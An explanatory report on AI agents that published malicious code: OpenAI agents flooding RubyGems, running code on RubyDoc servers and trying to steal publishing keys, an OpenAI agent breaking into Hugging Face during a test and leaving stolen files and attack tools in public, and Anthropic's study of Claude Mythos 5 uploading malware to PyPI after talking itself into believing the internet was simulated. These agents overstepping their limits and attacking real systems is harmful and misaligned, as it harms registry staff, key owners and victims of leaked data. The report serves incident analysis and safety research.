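Mythos 5 published its malware during hacking exercises, but the OpenAI agents that flooded RubyGems with packages in May 2026 were doing a routine task. They were collecting publicly available meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of three London councils. Two months later, OpenAI models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face and left stolen files and attack tools in public repositories.

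### More than 2,000 packages in two days

*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) dates the agents' earliest package to 5 May. The agents submitted more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May, an average of over 40 an hour. On 12 May, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced that the registry was under "a major malicious attack". He added that most of the packages targeted the registry itself, but some carried exploits (quoted in Willison, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

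According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, RubyGems initially called the flood a DDoS attack, an attempt to overwhelm a service with traffic from many sources. It stopped accepting new accounts on 12 May. The next day it reported that the spam had stopped, and it removed more than 500 malicious packages. That is far fewer than 2,000, though the larger figure may count each version of a package separately. Registration reopened on 16 May.

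People who only install Ruby packages would hardly have noticed the attack. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, said at the time that the junk came only from newly registered accounts and that the attackers had compromised no existing package. The attack mainly affected the registry's staff, who spent hours cleaning up, and anyone who wanted to open an account that week.

OpenAI's agents got past RubyGems' email confirmation and opened many accounts, whereas PyPI's registration requirements delayed Mythos 5 for most of its session. Many agents can also work at once, so a platform may receive hundreds of uploads before its staff understand the first one.

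After the clean-up, the agents published five more packages on 26 and 27 May and another 83 in three hours on 18 June, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. The June burst was shorter than the May flood, and its hourly rate was about two-thirds of the May flood's average.

### Reading council agendas through a documentation service

Programmers often look up how to use a Ruby package on RubyDoc.info, which uses a tool called YARD to automatically build documentation for every package on RubyGems. While building the documentation, YARD can run a script that the package's author has included, which The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) describes as a design quirk. Anyone who could publish a Ruby package could therefore run code on RubyDoc's servers.

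Suppose an agent wants the committee papers of Southwark council. It publishes a RubyGems package containing a script, and RubyDoc downloads the package and runs the script. The script collects pages from the council's website and publishes them on RubyGems as a new package. The agent can then download the new package and read the papers. Kitts and colleagues worked only from the public packages, so they don't know how often this succeeded or why the agents chose such a roundabout method.

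In *AI agents attacked RubyGems, and nobody noticed for months*, Heaton (2026) reports that Aaron Patterson, one of the main contributors to the Ruby language, examined the code and confirmed how it used RubyDoc. Heaton points out that publishing the package was enough to make the code run, without anyone installing it. The same was nearly true of the PyPI package that security scanners ran, and of the setup script that ran in GitHub's Dependabot containers. In all three cases, the code ran on machines belonging to services that automatically process other people's software.

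The agents also tried to store data in RubyGems' webhooks, which are automatic messages that the registry sends to a user's chosen address when someone publishes a package. RubyGems limited the use of webhooks during the flood.

Much of this looks like trial and error. Some packages have names such as oailamtest1, oailamtest2 and oailamtest3, where "lam" is presumably short for Lambeth, another of the three councils (the third was Wandsworth). The agents ran their experiments on the registry rather than privately, so each attempt became another public package.

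### An attempt to take other people's keys

Some of the packages did more than fetch public documents. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had tried to steal other users' API keys through a flaw in the registry's server. An API key is a long string of characters that works like a password, and programmers use one to identify themselves when they publish to RubyGems from a command line. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, dates the attempted theft to 12 May, when nobody at RubyGems knew about the flaw.

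Willison identifies it as the flaw that RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) describes. RubyGems keeps temporary copies of its responses on a network of servers so that the site loads quickly. A configuration mistake caused these servers to also keep copies of a sign-in response that contained a newly created key. For up to an hour, another person signing in through the same server with older software could receive that key instead of their own. Someone without an account could also collect it.

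A stolen key would have been much more dangerous than the junk packages because it would have let the agents publish a new version of any package the key's owner controlled, withdraw old versions, or add themselves as an owner. They couldn't have altered existing releases, but many users would have received the new version by default. Package owners who had turned on a second identity check for requests made with a key had protection against these actions.

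Software released before December 2020 used the vulnerable sign-in method. Such software still accounted for 18 per cent of command-line sign-ins in July 2026, and Apple's current version of macOS included it.

Luke Marshall of Truffle Security, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found the flaw independently and reported it on 6 July. RubyGems fixed it on 9 July, about eight weeks after the agents had tried to use it. Colby Swandale, who leads the RubyGems technical team, admitted, "We found this because someone told us, not because we saw it". Kitts and colleagues later found the agents' attempt by reading public packages, so an investigator could in principle have found the flaw the same way in May, but only by reading the right package among thousands of nearly worthless ones.

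Nobody has established whether the agents obtained any keys. RubyGems reviewed its access logs in July and found no sign of malicious use, but the logs covered only a recent period, and the company hadn't yet learned who was behind the May packages. Misuse would have been hard to spot even in complete logs, because RubyGems records everything done with a key under its owner's name. Only the network address and the software in use could reveal that someone else had used it.

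RubyGems therefore cancelled every key of the affected type instead of relying on the logs. It also asked owners to check their packages for versions they hadn't published and for unfamiliar co-owners, since cancelling a key wouldn't remove a thief who had already become an owner. A successful theft seems unlikely but possible. No package owner has complained, which is probably better evidence than the logs.

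### The hunt for a human attacker

Joseph Edwards, a researcher at the software security company Socket, analysed the packages on 13 May and named the campaign GemStuffer. *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) counts 155 packages and versions. Most had few or no downloads, and Edwards concluded that they weren't designed to infect large numbers of programmers.

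Edwards couldn't determine the attacker's purpose. One possibility was an automated program that collected web pages and misused RubyGems to store them, which now looks close to the truth. Edwards also considered ordinary spam, a prototype of a self-spreading program, and a deliberate test of how easily someone could abuse a registry. The attacker might also have been using the councils' websites to show what they could do to government systems.

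Edwards took the way the code saved its files as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", but language models can also write fluent Ruby, so this is weak evidence of a human expert. The packages used at least three publishing keys, which Edwards interpreted as a precaution that would let the campaign continue if RubyGems cancelled one. A simpler explanation is a swarm, meaning a large number of agents working at the same time. Agents that open separate accounts get separate keys, whether or not they have planned for losing one.

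The assumption of a human attacker also affected the advice. Edwards believed that someone had placed the code on victims' machines by an unknown route, and told security teams to look for that route on their own systems. At least some of the code was on RubyDoc's server. Socket's list of telltale files included names beginning with "rubydocran", but these were hard to interpret before anyone knew about the documentation trick.

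The Hacker News wrote in May that the aim was unclear because the stolen information was already public. A human thief would have little reason to take it, since anyone can open a council's meeting calendar in a browser and nobody would pay for a copy. The method makes more sense for an agent that can reach a package registry but can't open the council's website directly.

### How researchers traced the packages to OpenAI

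Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was the first to notice that AI agents had probably uploaded packages to RubyGems. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, who runs the non-profit research group Nightingale Collective, investigated and published their findings on 11 September. All three had helped to write a report on OpenAI agents that took over a little-used German wiki, also in May. Those agents had to look up information on the web within a time limit, and they used the wiki to ask each other for answers, pool results and share ways round their restrictions. OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its.

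The packages' names and author details suggested a link to OpenAI. Hundreds of packages had names containing "oai", a common abbreviation for the company. Fifteen listed "oai" as the author, and another gave a contact email address beginning with "openai". Someone who wanted to blame the company could have added these details, although it would be odd for a hoaxer to leave them unexplained for four months.

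The researchers also ran some packages through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, and it classified them as entirely AI-generated. This is the weakest part of their case, because human criminals also use language models to write code. The result also can't show which company's model wrote the packages or whether the model was working without supervision.

The similarities with the wiki are more persuasive, and Willison considers them the best evidence. The agents that returned to RubyGems in June tried to reach 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. In May they looked for different files, mostly from UK local government, but used similar methods. For example, 1,397 packages mention r.jina.ai, a service that fetches a web page and returns its text, which the wiki agents had used heavily. Many packages also mention example.com, an address the wiki agents had used to test whether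 they could post.

The shared files connect the wiki most directly with the 83 packages from June. The case for linking the 2,000 packages from May to the wiki rests more on their names and methods, a difference that news reports tend to overlook. The case is still strong, because the researchers didn't publicly describe the wiki agents' habits until September, and an impostor in May would have had to work them out independently.

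Constantin notes that the researchers call their own evidence circumstantial. OpenAI then removed most of the doubt about who was responsible by saying, in a statement Muncaster quotes, that its agents had used RubyGems to access the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". It promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of its agents' activity in training and evaluation. Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the agents.

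In its statement, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had used RubyGems, but didn't say how many packages they had published, whether they had run code on RubyDoc's servers or whether they had tried to steal keys. Some headlines imply that it confirmed more. The evidence on those three points comes from the packages, and for RubyDoc also from Patterson's separate examination of the code. RubyGems says it can't tell who wrote the packages, and it apparently hadn't heard from OpenAI before the researchers published their findings.

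Willison asked how many similar incidents remained undiscovered. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents, along with a new process for staff to report problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

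### A harmless task and a malicious method

OpenAI called the tasks benign, but one of its agents described its program in a code comment as a "malicious crawler/exfil for Southwark Jan 2026 docs". "Exfil" is short for exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data. The two descriptions are compatible because reading a council's agenda is harmless, but secretly running a program on someone else's server to read it is not, and neither is looking for strangers' publishing keys while doing so.

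The comment is weak evidence that the agent recognised its method as an attack. Some of the scripts had names such as "evil" and "payload", which are common in published examples of hacking code, and the agent may have been imitating the style. OpenAI has the agents' written reasoning, which could show whether they considered asking for help or giving up on a page they couldn't open, but the researchers had no access to it.

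Anthropic and AISI knew they were running dangerous tests when Mythos 5 published its malware. A developer would have much less reason to worry about an agent that looks up committee meetings. A developer that closely watched only its hacking tests could miss an agent that starts with an ordinary question and turns to hacking when a website won't open.

The number of agents made the harm worse. If one agent uploads a few junk packages, a registry can remove them in minutes. But when many agents have similar tasks, meet the same obstacle and try similar ways around it, their uploads can look like a coordinated attack even if none of them intended one. RubyGems' staff had to treat the flood of uploads as an attack because they couldn't see what the agents were trying to do.

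### Stolen files and attack tools left in public

The Hugging Face intrusion did begin with a hacking task. In July 2026, an agent running on several OpenAI models was being tested on its ability to find and exploit software flaws. It broke into Hugging Face's systems instead, apparently to find the test's solutions. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that it used only internally. GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI also tested in its cyber ranges, was involved too.

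According to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Hugging Face wrote in a blog post that the attack was "different from anything we had handled before", and OpenAI admitted its agent's role the following week.

During the intrusion, the agent used two public repositories as a dead drop, a place where one person leaves material for another to collect. The security company HiddenLayer noticed the repositories through routine monitoring while the attack was under way. Its software listed 547 objects in the repositories and their change histories and retrieved 510 of them, or 93 per cent. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* summarises the repositories' contents but doesn't name the site that hosted them.

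Most of what the agent published was its own working material. HiddenLayer found the source code of dozens of separately named sets of tools, the output of commands the agent had run, and four different command-and-control programs, which attackers use to send instructions to machines they have broken into. The agent also published files it had stolen, with their contents largely intact.

Unlike the packages on RubyGems and PyPI, much of the material in these repositories was closer to what GitHub calls "at-rest code". It wouldn't have infected a programmer who came across it, but the agent was using it in a live intrusion.

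The stolen files were the more serious disclosure. This agent put them where HiddenLayer's software could collect them automatically, and a criminal's software could have done the same. An ordinary thief has reason to keep stolen data private, to sell it or demand a ransom. Deleting a repository doesn't remove copies others have already made, so the victim may have to treat everything in it as permanently public.

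Stolen files that an agent posts may contain passwords or access keys, which other attackers could use for further break-ins. OpenAI found that during the Hugging Face attack, its own agents had used credentials that organisations with no part in the test had left exposed in public.

HiddenLayer presents its report as a companion to the technical timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. Outside researchers could study the agent's tools, and Kitts and colleagues could reconstruct the RubyGems campaign, because the agents had left their work on public sites. If the agents had kept their files on a private server, they would have exposed fewer people's data, but outsiders would have depended much more on what OpenAI chose to tell them.

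## How fast and how far does published malicious code spread?

A registry can stop new downloads of a malicious package by removing it, so the damage depends heavily on how many machines installed the package before then. If r(t) is the number of installs per hour at time t, the total number of installs is

N = ∫ r(t) dt

where the integral runs from the moment of posting to the moment of removal. The time between those two moments is the exposure window, T. When the install rate is constant, the formula reduces to N = rT.

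Mythos 5's package on PyPI had 15 installs in about an hour. Anthropic believes that security vendors' scanners made all of them. If so, the figure measures how fast scanners find a new package, not how many ordinary users it reaches. The hourly rate can't be used to predict a full day's installs, because a scanner has little reason to install the same version twice and its rate probably falls quickly. Programmers may not install the package at all until one of them follows a setup guide or mistypes a package name.

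A hijacked package already has users. If it normally gets 10 million downloads a week, a new release averages about 59,500 downloads an hour (10 million divided by 168). A new package with 15 installs an hour would need more than five months to reach that many.

### From downloads to affected machines

The 59,500 figure overestimates the number of victims because many of those downloads are of older versions. Careful projects pin their dependencies, meaning they name an exact version and keep installing it after a newer one appears. If f is the share of installs that take the newest version, the estimate becomes N = frT.

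In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of litellm, a Python library that connects programs to language models. PyPI's incident report on the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks (2026) puts the library's normal rate at about 1,700 installs a minute. The malicious versions drew over 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, or about 780 a minute. PyPI concludes that between 40 and 50 per cent of installs were unpinned, meaning they did not specify an exact version. At the same share, a package with 10 million weekly downloads would deliver roughly 24,000 to 30,000 malicious copies an hour.

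Some of those copies would go to machines that nobody uses for programming. Tenable's *Download pumping* reports that harmless test packages the security company published on npm received 136 to 158 automated downloads per version. Such downloads are a tiny share of the total for a package like litellm, but they can be nearly all the downloads of an obscure one. Attackers exploit this by publishing many versions of a package to make it look popular. The publishers of one malicious package, ambar-src, uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours and added the malware three days later. The package eventually had 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads, which automated traffic could easily explain.

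Downloads also count a build server again each time it fetches the package, and they include copies whose code never runs.

Download counts can also understate the number of affected machines, because a large company may download a package once to an internal registry and then serve it to hundreds of employees. Downloads are therefore a rough guide to scale, and for popular packages they usually overstate the number of affected machines by a lot.

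### How long hijacked packages stay up

On 8 September 2025, an attacker used a fake npm support email to take over the account of a well-known JavaScript developer. The attacker then published malicious versions of chalk, debug and other packages that a large share of JavaScript software depends on. The security company Aikido detected them within five minutes and announced the attack within the hour, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Wiz's *Widespread npm Supply Chain Attack* estimates that the malicious versions were available for about two hours.

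On 17 November 2026, a more recent hijack hit agent-framework, a Python package for Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* reports that the malicious versions stole cloud and build-system credentials every time Python started. The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month, so an average 45-minute window would include about 200, counting any downloads of older versions.

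| Hijacked package | First detection or report | Time online | Measured or estimated reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| chalk, debug and others (npm, September 2025) | 5 minutes | About 2 hours | Malicious code in at least 10% of cloud environments |
| litellm (PyPI, March 2026) | 1 hour 19 minutes | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads |
| telnyx (PyPI, March 2026) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3 hours 42 minutes | No figure in PyPI's report |
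| agent-framework (PyPI, November 2026) | No time in Aikido's report | About 45 minutes | About 200 downloads, estimated from the monthly average |

If npm had removed the hijacked chalk and debug packages as soon as Aikido detected them, the exposure would have lasted about a twenty-fourth as long. A hijack of the duckdb packages, apparently by the same attacker, lasted seven to nine hours, according to Semgrep's *chalk, debug and color on npm compromised in new supply chain attack* (2025).

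Wiz's data also shows that malicious code can spread widely and do little harm. Before the attack, 99 per cent of the cloud environments in its data contained at least one of the packages, and the malicious code got into at least 10 per cent of environments. But the code was designed to redirect cryptocurrency payments in a web browser, so it could steal only from people who made such payments on an affected website. Reported thefts were minimal. Wiz thinks the main harm was the time companies spent checking their systems. Code that stole passwords from every machine it reached would have done much more harm.

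The litellm malware, which stole credentials, was discovered partly by luck. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that a bug made the malware start copies of itself until it crashed a machine. The first report came after 79 minutes and might have taken much longer without the bug. PyPI took another 72 minutes to quarantine the package, though it received 13 user reports.

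LiteLLM's *Security Update* says its malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's longer figure is more plausible, because all 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the library's average for all versions combined.

These windows of a few hours seem to be typical of hijacks. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), a study of package registries, found that refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out most of the malicious releases it reconstructed. But researchers can study only attacks that somebody has caught. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. Together, the packages averaged about 35 downloads a day. At their average rate, the malicious litellm versions passed 40,000 downloads in less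 than an hour.

### Code that copies itself

A worm steals publishing credentials and uses them to post copies of itself in its victims' packages. Its spread resembles a branching process, in which each infection causes some number of new infections. The average of that number, R, largely determines whether the outbreak grows or dies out.

Suppose each infected maintainer has 20 packages, five machines install each poisoned package before the registry removes it, and one machine in 50 holds another maintainer's publishing credentials. Each infected maintainer then leads to an average of R = 20 × 5 × 1/50 = 2 more. Starting from one maintainer, the worm infects 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 more over five rounds, for a total of 63 maintainers, including the first, and 1,260 packages.

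If the registry removes packages four times as fast, so that an average of only 1.25 machines install each one, R falls to 0.5. The expected total over the whole outbreak is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2 maintainers. Removing an ordinary malicious package four times as fast prevents about three-quarters of the installs, but the same improvement against a worm can prevent a large outbreak by bringing R below 1.

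*AgentWorm* (2026) applies this threshold to malicious instructions that pass from one AI agent to another. The most resistant model it tested was infected in 40 per cent of attempts. At that rate, an infected agent that contacts five others in each cycle infects two of them on average, so R is 2. The resulting forecast of an outbreak among 40,000 agents is based on laboratory tests and depends on the assumption of five contacts.

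Worms have spread on npm since at least September 2025, when the first Shai-Hulud worm appeared. It stole secrets from programmers' machines and published them on GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attack* reports that the attack began on 14 September, that an engineer flagged it the next day, and that it hit more than 180 packages in total through over 40 developer accounts. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says GitHub learned of the attack on 14 September and removed over 500 packages.

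A second version followed on 24 November 2025. It could infect up to 100 packages per victim, according to Datadog Security Labs, compared with 20 in the example above. CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack* puts the first warning at about 03:16 UTC. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath*, three of the affected publishers reported that their infected packages were gone that morning, the earliest by 09:30 and the latest by 11:46, or roughly six to eight and a half hours after the warning.

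The Shai-Hulud 2.0 worm published stolen data in new GitHub repositories, which let researchers estimate how many victims it had. Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* counts over 29,000 repositories but only about 12,000 different machines. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* warns that one developer could account for several repositories. Entro Security's *Banks, Governments, Fortune 500 Tech* traced the data to 1,195 organisations. Wiz estimates that only 23 per cent of the infections were on developers' own machines, and many of the others were on automated build systems, which install packages all day without anyone watching and often hold the credentials needed to publish new ones.

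The ChainDrop worm, a descendant of Shai-Hulud, spread faster still. On 4 August 2026, an attacker who controlled a maintainer's GitHub account published a malicious version of keyv, a data-storage library with over 150 million weekly downloads. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) gives the release time as 09:35 UTC. An infected package from a different publisher appeared three minutes later. The first public alarm came at 10:17, and npm restored a safe version of keyv at around 11:15. By 13:20 the worm had reached 2,212 versions across 444 packages. Restoring keyv did not stop the worm because it was already using credentials from other victims.

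Three groups of packages, each published under a shared prefix, accounted for 293 of the 433 packages that the worm infected by itself. In the November outbreak, two packages caused over 60 per cent of the infections. An average like R = 2 hides this unevenness. Most infections may cause no others, while one company with a hundred packages and a badly protected credential accounts for much of the outbreak.

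Headlines about ChainDrop emphasised its potential reach. The two billion figure in Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) is the combined normal traffic of every affected package. Confirmed infections were far fewer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found 453 repositories of stolen data under five accounts and saw the worm run in 10 environments. These counts are surely too low, since a company sees only part of the internet. Counting repositories would also miss some thefts, because the worm normally sent stolen data to the attacker's own server and used GitHub only as a fallback, according to Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026).

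But two billion is probably much further from the truth. The malicious keyv was version 6.0.0, and npm's usual rules don't automatically move a project from version 5 to version 6. The worm also relied on install scripts, which npm 12 had begun to block by default the month before.

Public accounts of the packages that AI agents published don't describe any that copied themselves in this way. Mythos 5 used stolen credentials to enter a database, not to publish more packages. OpenAI's agents did try to steal publishing keys from RubyGems, and a worm needs such keys to spread.

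### What remains after removal

Many companies and universities run mirrors that copy new packages automatically but don't always copy deletions. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found malicious packages on PyPI mirrors around the world and attributed their survival partly to the way some mirroring software works. *IntelliRadar* (2024) found over 1,000 malicious packages on several popular Chinese mirrors. Users had downloaded one of these packages from mirrors more than 600 times.

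Other languages besides Python have this problem too. Go programmers often download packages through a central service that keeps its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that malicious packages frequently remained available there long after their source code had disappeared from GitHub. During the November 2025 worm outbreak, an automatic process copied an infected npm package into Maven, a registry for Java, though Wiz saw no active spread there.

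The same outbreak best shows what happens after a registry has cleaned up. Wiz counted over 25,000 new repositories of stolen data on the first day. For the next month, 100 to 200 more appeared every day, for a total of 3,000 to 6,000. About 5 per cent of these late infections came from companies' private registries and from copies stored on local machines.

Over 90 per cent of the infections came from one infected add-on for code editors. The add-on's registry withdrew the malicious version, 1.0.1, on 26 November and went back to 1.0.0. Editors that already had 1.0.1 kept it because 1.0.0 had a lower version number. The infections almost stopped after 24 December, when the publisher released a clean version, 1.1.0, that the editors installed automatically.

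The maintainer of debug had used the same remedy in September, publishing a clean release with a higher version number five days after the hijack. This is harder with a new package like Mythos 5's, which has no honest maintainer to publish a clean release, so affected users have to find and delete the package themselves.

Malicious code can also become part of other software. When a company builds a website or a software image (a ready-to-run copy of a program and everything it needs), it includes whatever package versions its build system just installed. Updating a package later doesn't change what the company has already built. OSV's *GHSA-4x49-vf9v-38px* (2025), the security advisory for the debug package, therefore tells developers to clear their stored copies and rebuild any browser code from scratch.

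Stolen credentials may last longest. A week after the November outbreak, over 60 per cent of the leaked npm publishing tokens still worked. By 28 December, their owners or npm had cancelled more than 90 per cent, but about half of the leaked cloud credentials remained valid. On 25 December, the cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet reported that a malicious update to its browser extension had led to thefts of $7 million. Wiz found that the worm had leaked credentials that could have let an attacker publish such an update, and Trust Wallet later said it had "high confidence" that the incidents were probably related. If so, the worm's most expensive known consequence came a month after npm had removed the packages.

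A registry can cancel credentials in bulk, which also reduces a worm's R. The clean-up after another wave in May 2026 invalidated about 61,000 npm tokens, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. But npm can't cancel keys to cloud accounts or clean up files outside its registry. ChainDrop planted files in victims' GitHub repositories that would restart the malware when a programmer opened the project in a common code editor or began a session with Claude Code.

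Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that a worm that researchers had already documented reappeared in four npm releases in September after a 111-day gap.

### When the published code is an exploit

The install formula doesn't fit an exploit posted for others to read, since its victims never download it. What matters is how many systems still have the flaw while attackers can use the code. If V(t) is the number of vulnerable systems on day t and a(t) is the daily chance that someone successfully attacks any one of them, the expected number of successful attacks is

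A = ∫ a(t)V(t) dt

and the integral continues until nobody is running the vulnerable software. Deleting the exploit from GitHub may do little to shorten that period if attackers have already copied it.

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 servers are vulnerable, and their owners install the fix fast enough to halve the number still unpatched every week. If attackers can break into 1 per cent of the unpatched servers each day from the start, they make about 1,000 successful attacks in all. If they first need two weeks to develop their own exploit, the total falls to about 250. A public exploit that saves them those two weeks therefore adds about 750 attacks.

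A public exploit helps attackers less if they can quickly write their own. Infosecurity Magazine reported in August 2026 that groups linked to China were weaponising new vulnerabilities in under a day. In the example, a public exploit adds only about 100 attacks if a group needs one day rather than two weeks to write its own. The magazine's report covers capable groups and newly known flaws, so it doesn't show how soon attacks follow the release of a public exploit. Public exploits probably help less skilled attackers most, since they might never have managed the attack otherwise.

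The attack tools that OpenAI's agent left in public repositories during the Hugging Face intrusion fit this second formula better than the first.

### Why some uploads reach thousands of machines and others almost none

Existing trust in a package makes the largest difference to its install rate. Litellm's normal traffic was roughly 400 times that of agent-framework, but its malicious versions were online only about three times as long. Popularity therefore explains far more than removal speed of the gap between litellm's 119,000 downloads and agent-framework's 200 or so. For the same reason, the attempt on myNetwork was potentially worse than uploading an unknown package, even though myNetwork seems to have had few users.

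Popular packages also have more users who might notice something wrong. Thirteen users reported litellm to PyPI within hours, whereas the eight npm packages that Arghire describes had few downloads over three years. A high install rate may therefore tend to come with a short exposure window. The most dangerous package would be popular and contain malware that is hard to notice, and litellm could have come much closer to this if its malware hadn't crashed a machine.

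The number of existing users who receive a malicious release before anyone notices it depends on how many update automatically. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official software image were not affected by the attack because the image used pinned versions, which do not update automatically. Automatic updates can also deliver the repair, as they did for the editor add-on. A user who has pinned a malicious version may keep it long after other users have received the clean one.

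The number of uploads matters even when each package has almost no users, because staff who are removing junk have less time to find a package that steals keys. PyPI gets about 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a flood like the one on RubyGems, with more than 2,000 uploads in two days, could more than double the number its reviewers and scanners have to check.

More uploads also produce more automated installs. At the rates Tenable measured on npm, 2,000 new versions would draw about 270,000 to 320,000 automated downloads. Most would go to mirrors, which only store the files, or to well-isolated scanners. But one scanner that holds a working password can be enough for a break-in, as happened with Mythos 5's package.

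## Why did the agents go ahead, and did they know the internet was real?

Claude Mythos 5 wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack, and more than 1,300 actions later it published its package. This may have been an honest mistake, because it had been falsely told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Or it may have had good evidence that the internet was real and explained it away so that it could continue.

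In July, Anthropic mostly believed the agents had made an honest mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, it blamed both its own operational security and the models. In its September assessment, Anthropic identified two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify what the model is doing. The other was recklessness, which means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic had seen milder forms of both. In a business test, for example, Claude Fable 5 talked itself into price-fixing after describing the practice as unethical.

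A model can be reckless without being biased. If it honestly thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it is about to put malware on the real PyPI, it should stop, because the only downside is an unsolved exercise. The charge of recklessness therefore doesn't depend on exactly what Mythos 5 believed.

### What Mythos 5 could recognise

Mythos 5's reasons for deciding that the internet was simulated were poor but not absurd. According to Anthropic's July account, it didn't recognise the organisations that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that somebody had staged the environment. A model's training data ends some time before people use the model, so a surprising date is normal and doesn't show that the environment is staged.

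It then kept to this conclusion whatever it found. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have interpreted the evidence correctly by showing fresh copies of the model the results of its actions, such as a server's reply, one at a time. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only three results, or about 1 per cent, as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

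This shows that Mythos 5 could recognise a real system. It is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies hadn't seen the rest of the session, including the prompt. A realistic web page should be less persuasive to someone who has been told that everything is simulated. Anthropic also asked the copies directly whether each result was real, whereas the original model was working on other things.

But enough evidence that the internet is real should outweigh a false prompt. Suppose the model starts with a 1 per cent chance that the internet is real, and each result is three times as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. After five independent results, the odds that it is real are 3⁵ to 99, or 243 to 99, which is a 71 per cent chance. The results weren't fully independent, because a designer who builds one convincing website might build many. Even so, to treat the internet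 as simulated, Mythos 5 had to assume that somebody had built email providers, text-message services and a cryptocurrency processor for a single exercise. It called this "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and carried on.

### Answers that changed with the question

Anthropic also paused the recorded session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to the upload, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88 per cent of its answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package. Evidence that the internet was real grew during this period, so an honest investigator would probably have become more worried.

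Some of the changes came just after Mythos 5 summarised its work. After the second summary, at about action 1,690, acknowledgement jumped from almost nothing to about 40 per cent. A summary contains no new facts about the internet, so the model's confidence must have depended partly on how its own notes described the situation. AISI's researchers saw a similar problem when the agent that attacked myNetwork called two real developers "personas" in its summary.

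Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators wouldn't see. This might mean the model suppresses its concerns when it writes to people, but promising privacy also hints that there is something to confess. Anthropic doesn't consider the effect large.

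Mythos 5's contradictions are harder to excuse. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 per cent of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent. In one exchange it gave a 5 per cent chance that its target was real, then cut the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent at most when asked why it was proceeding, although it had received no new evidence.

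These tests rely on the model's descriptions of itself, which may be incomplete. In August, Anthropic disclosed that in some training runs it had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Anthropic didn't say whether this affected Mythos 5.

### Changing the evidence

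Anthropic could test the model's behaviour more directly by replaying the session with the evidence changed (resampling), as AISI did with the myNetwork attack. If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, stronger signs of a real internet should have made it attack less.

In reruns, Anthropic changed the details Mythos 5 saw at action 58, when the model was exploring its connections, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. Some reruns included details that made the systems look real, such as genuine certificate information, and others included signs that they were fake. At action 67, the realistic details raised the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of reruns, whichever details it saw. At action 58, it did so in between about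 74 and 89 per cent. In one rerun, the model noted that it might have found the real package index and then wrote "proceeding regardless".

This is probably the best evidence against the honest-mistake explanation, but a model can say that something might be real without thinking it likely. When Anthropic followed some reruns with a question about real-world impact, the share of answers acknowledging it rose only from 10 to 17 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra evidence may have changed the model's wording much more than its estimate of how likely the internet was to be real.

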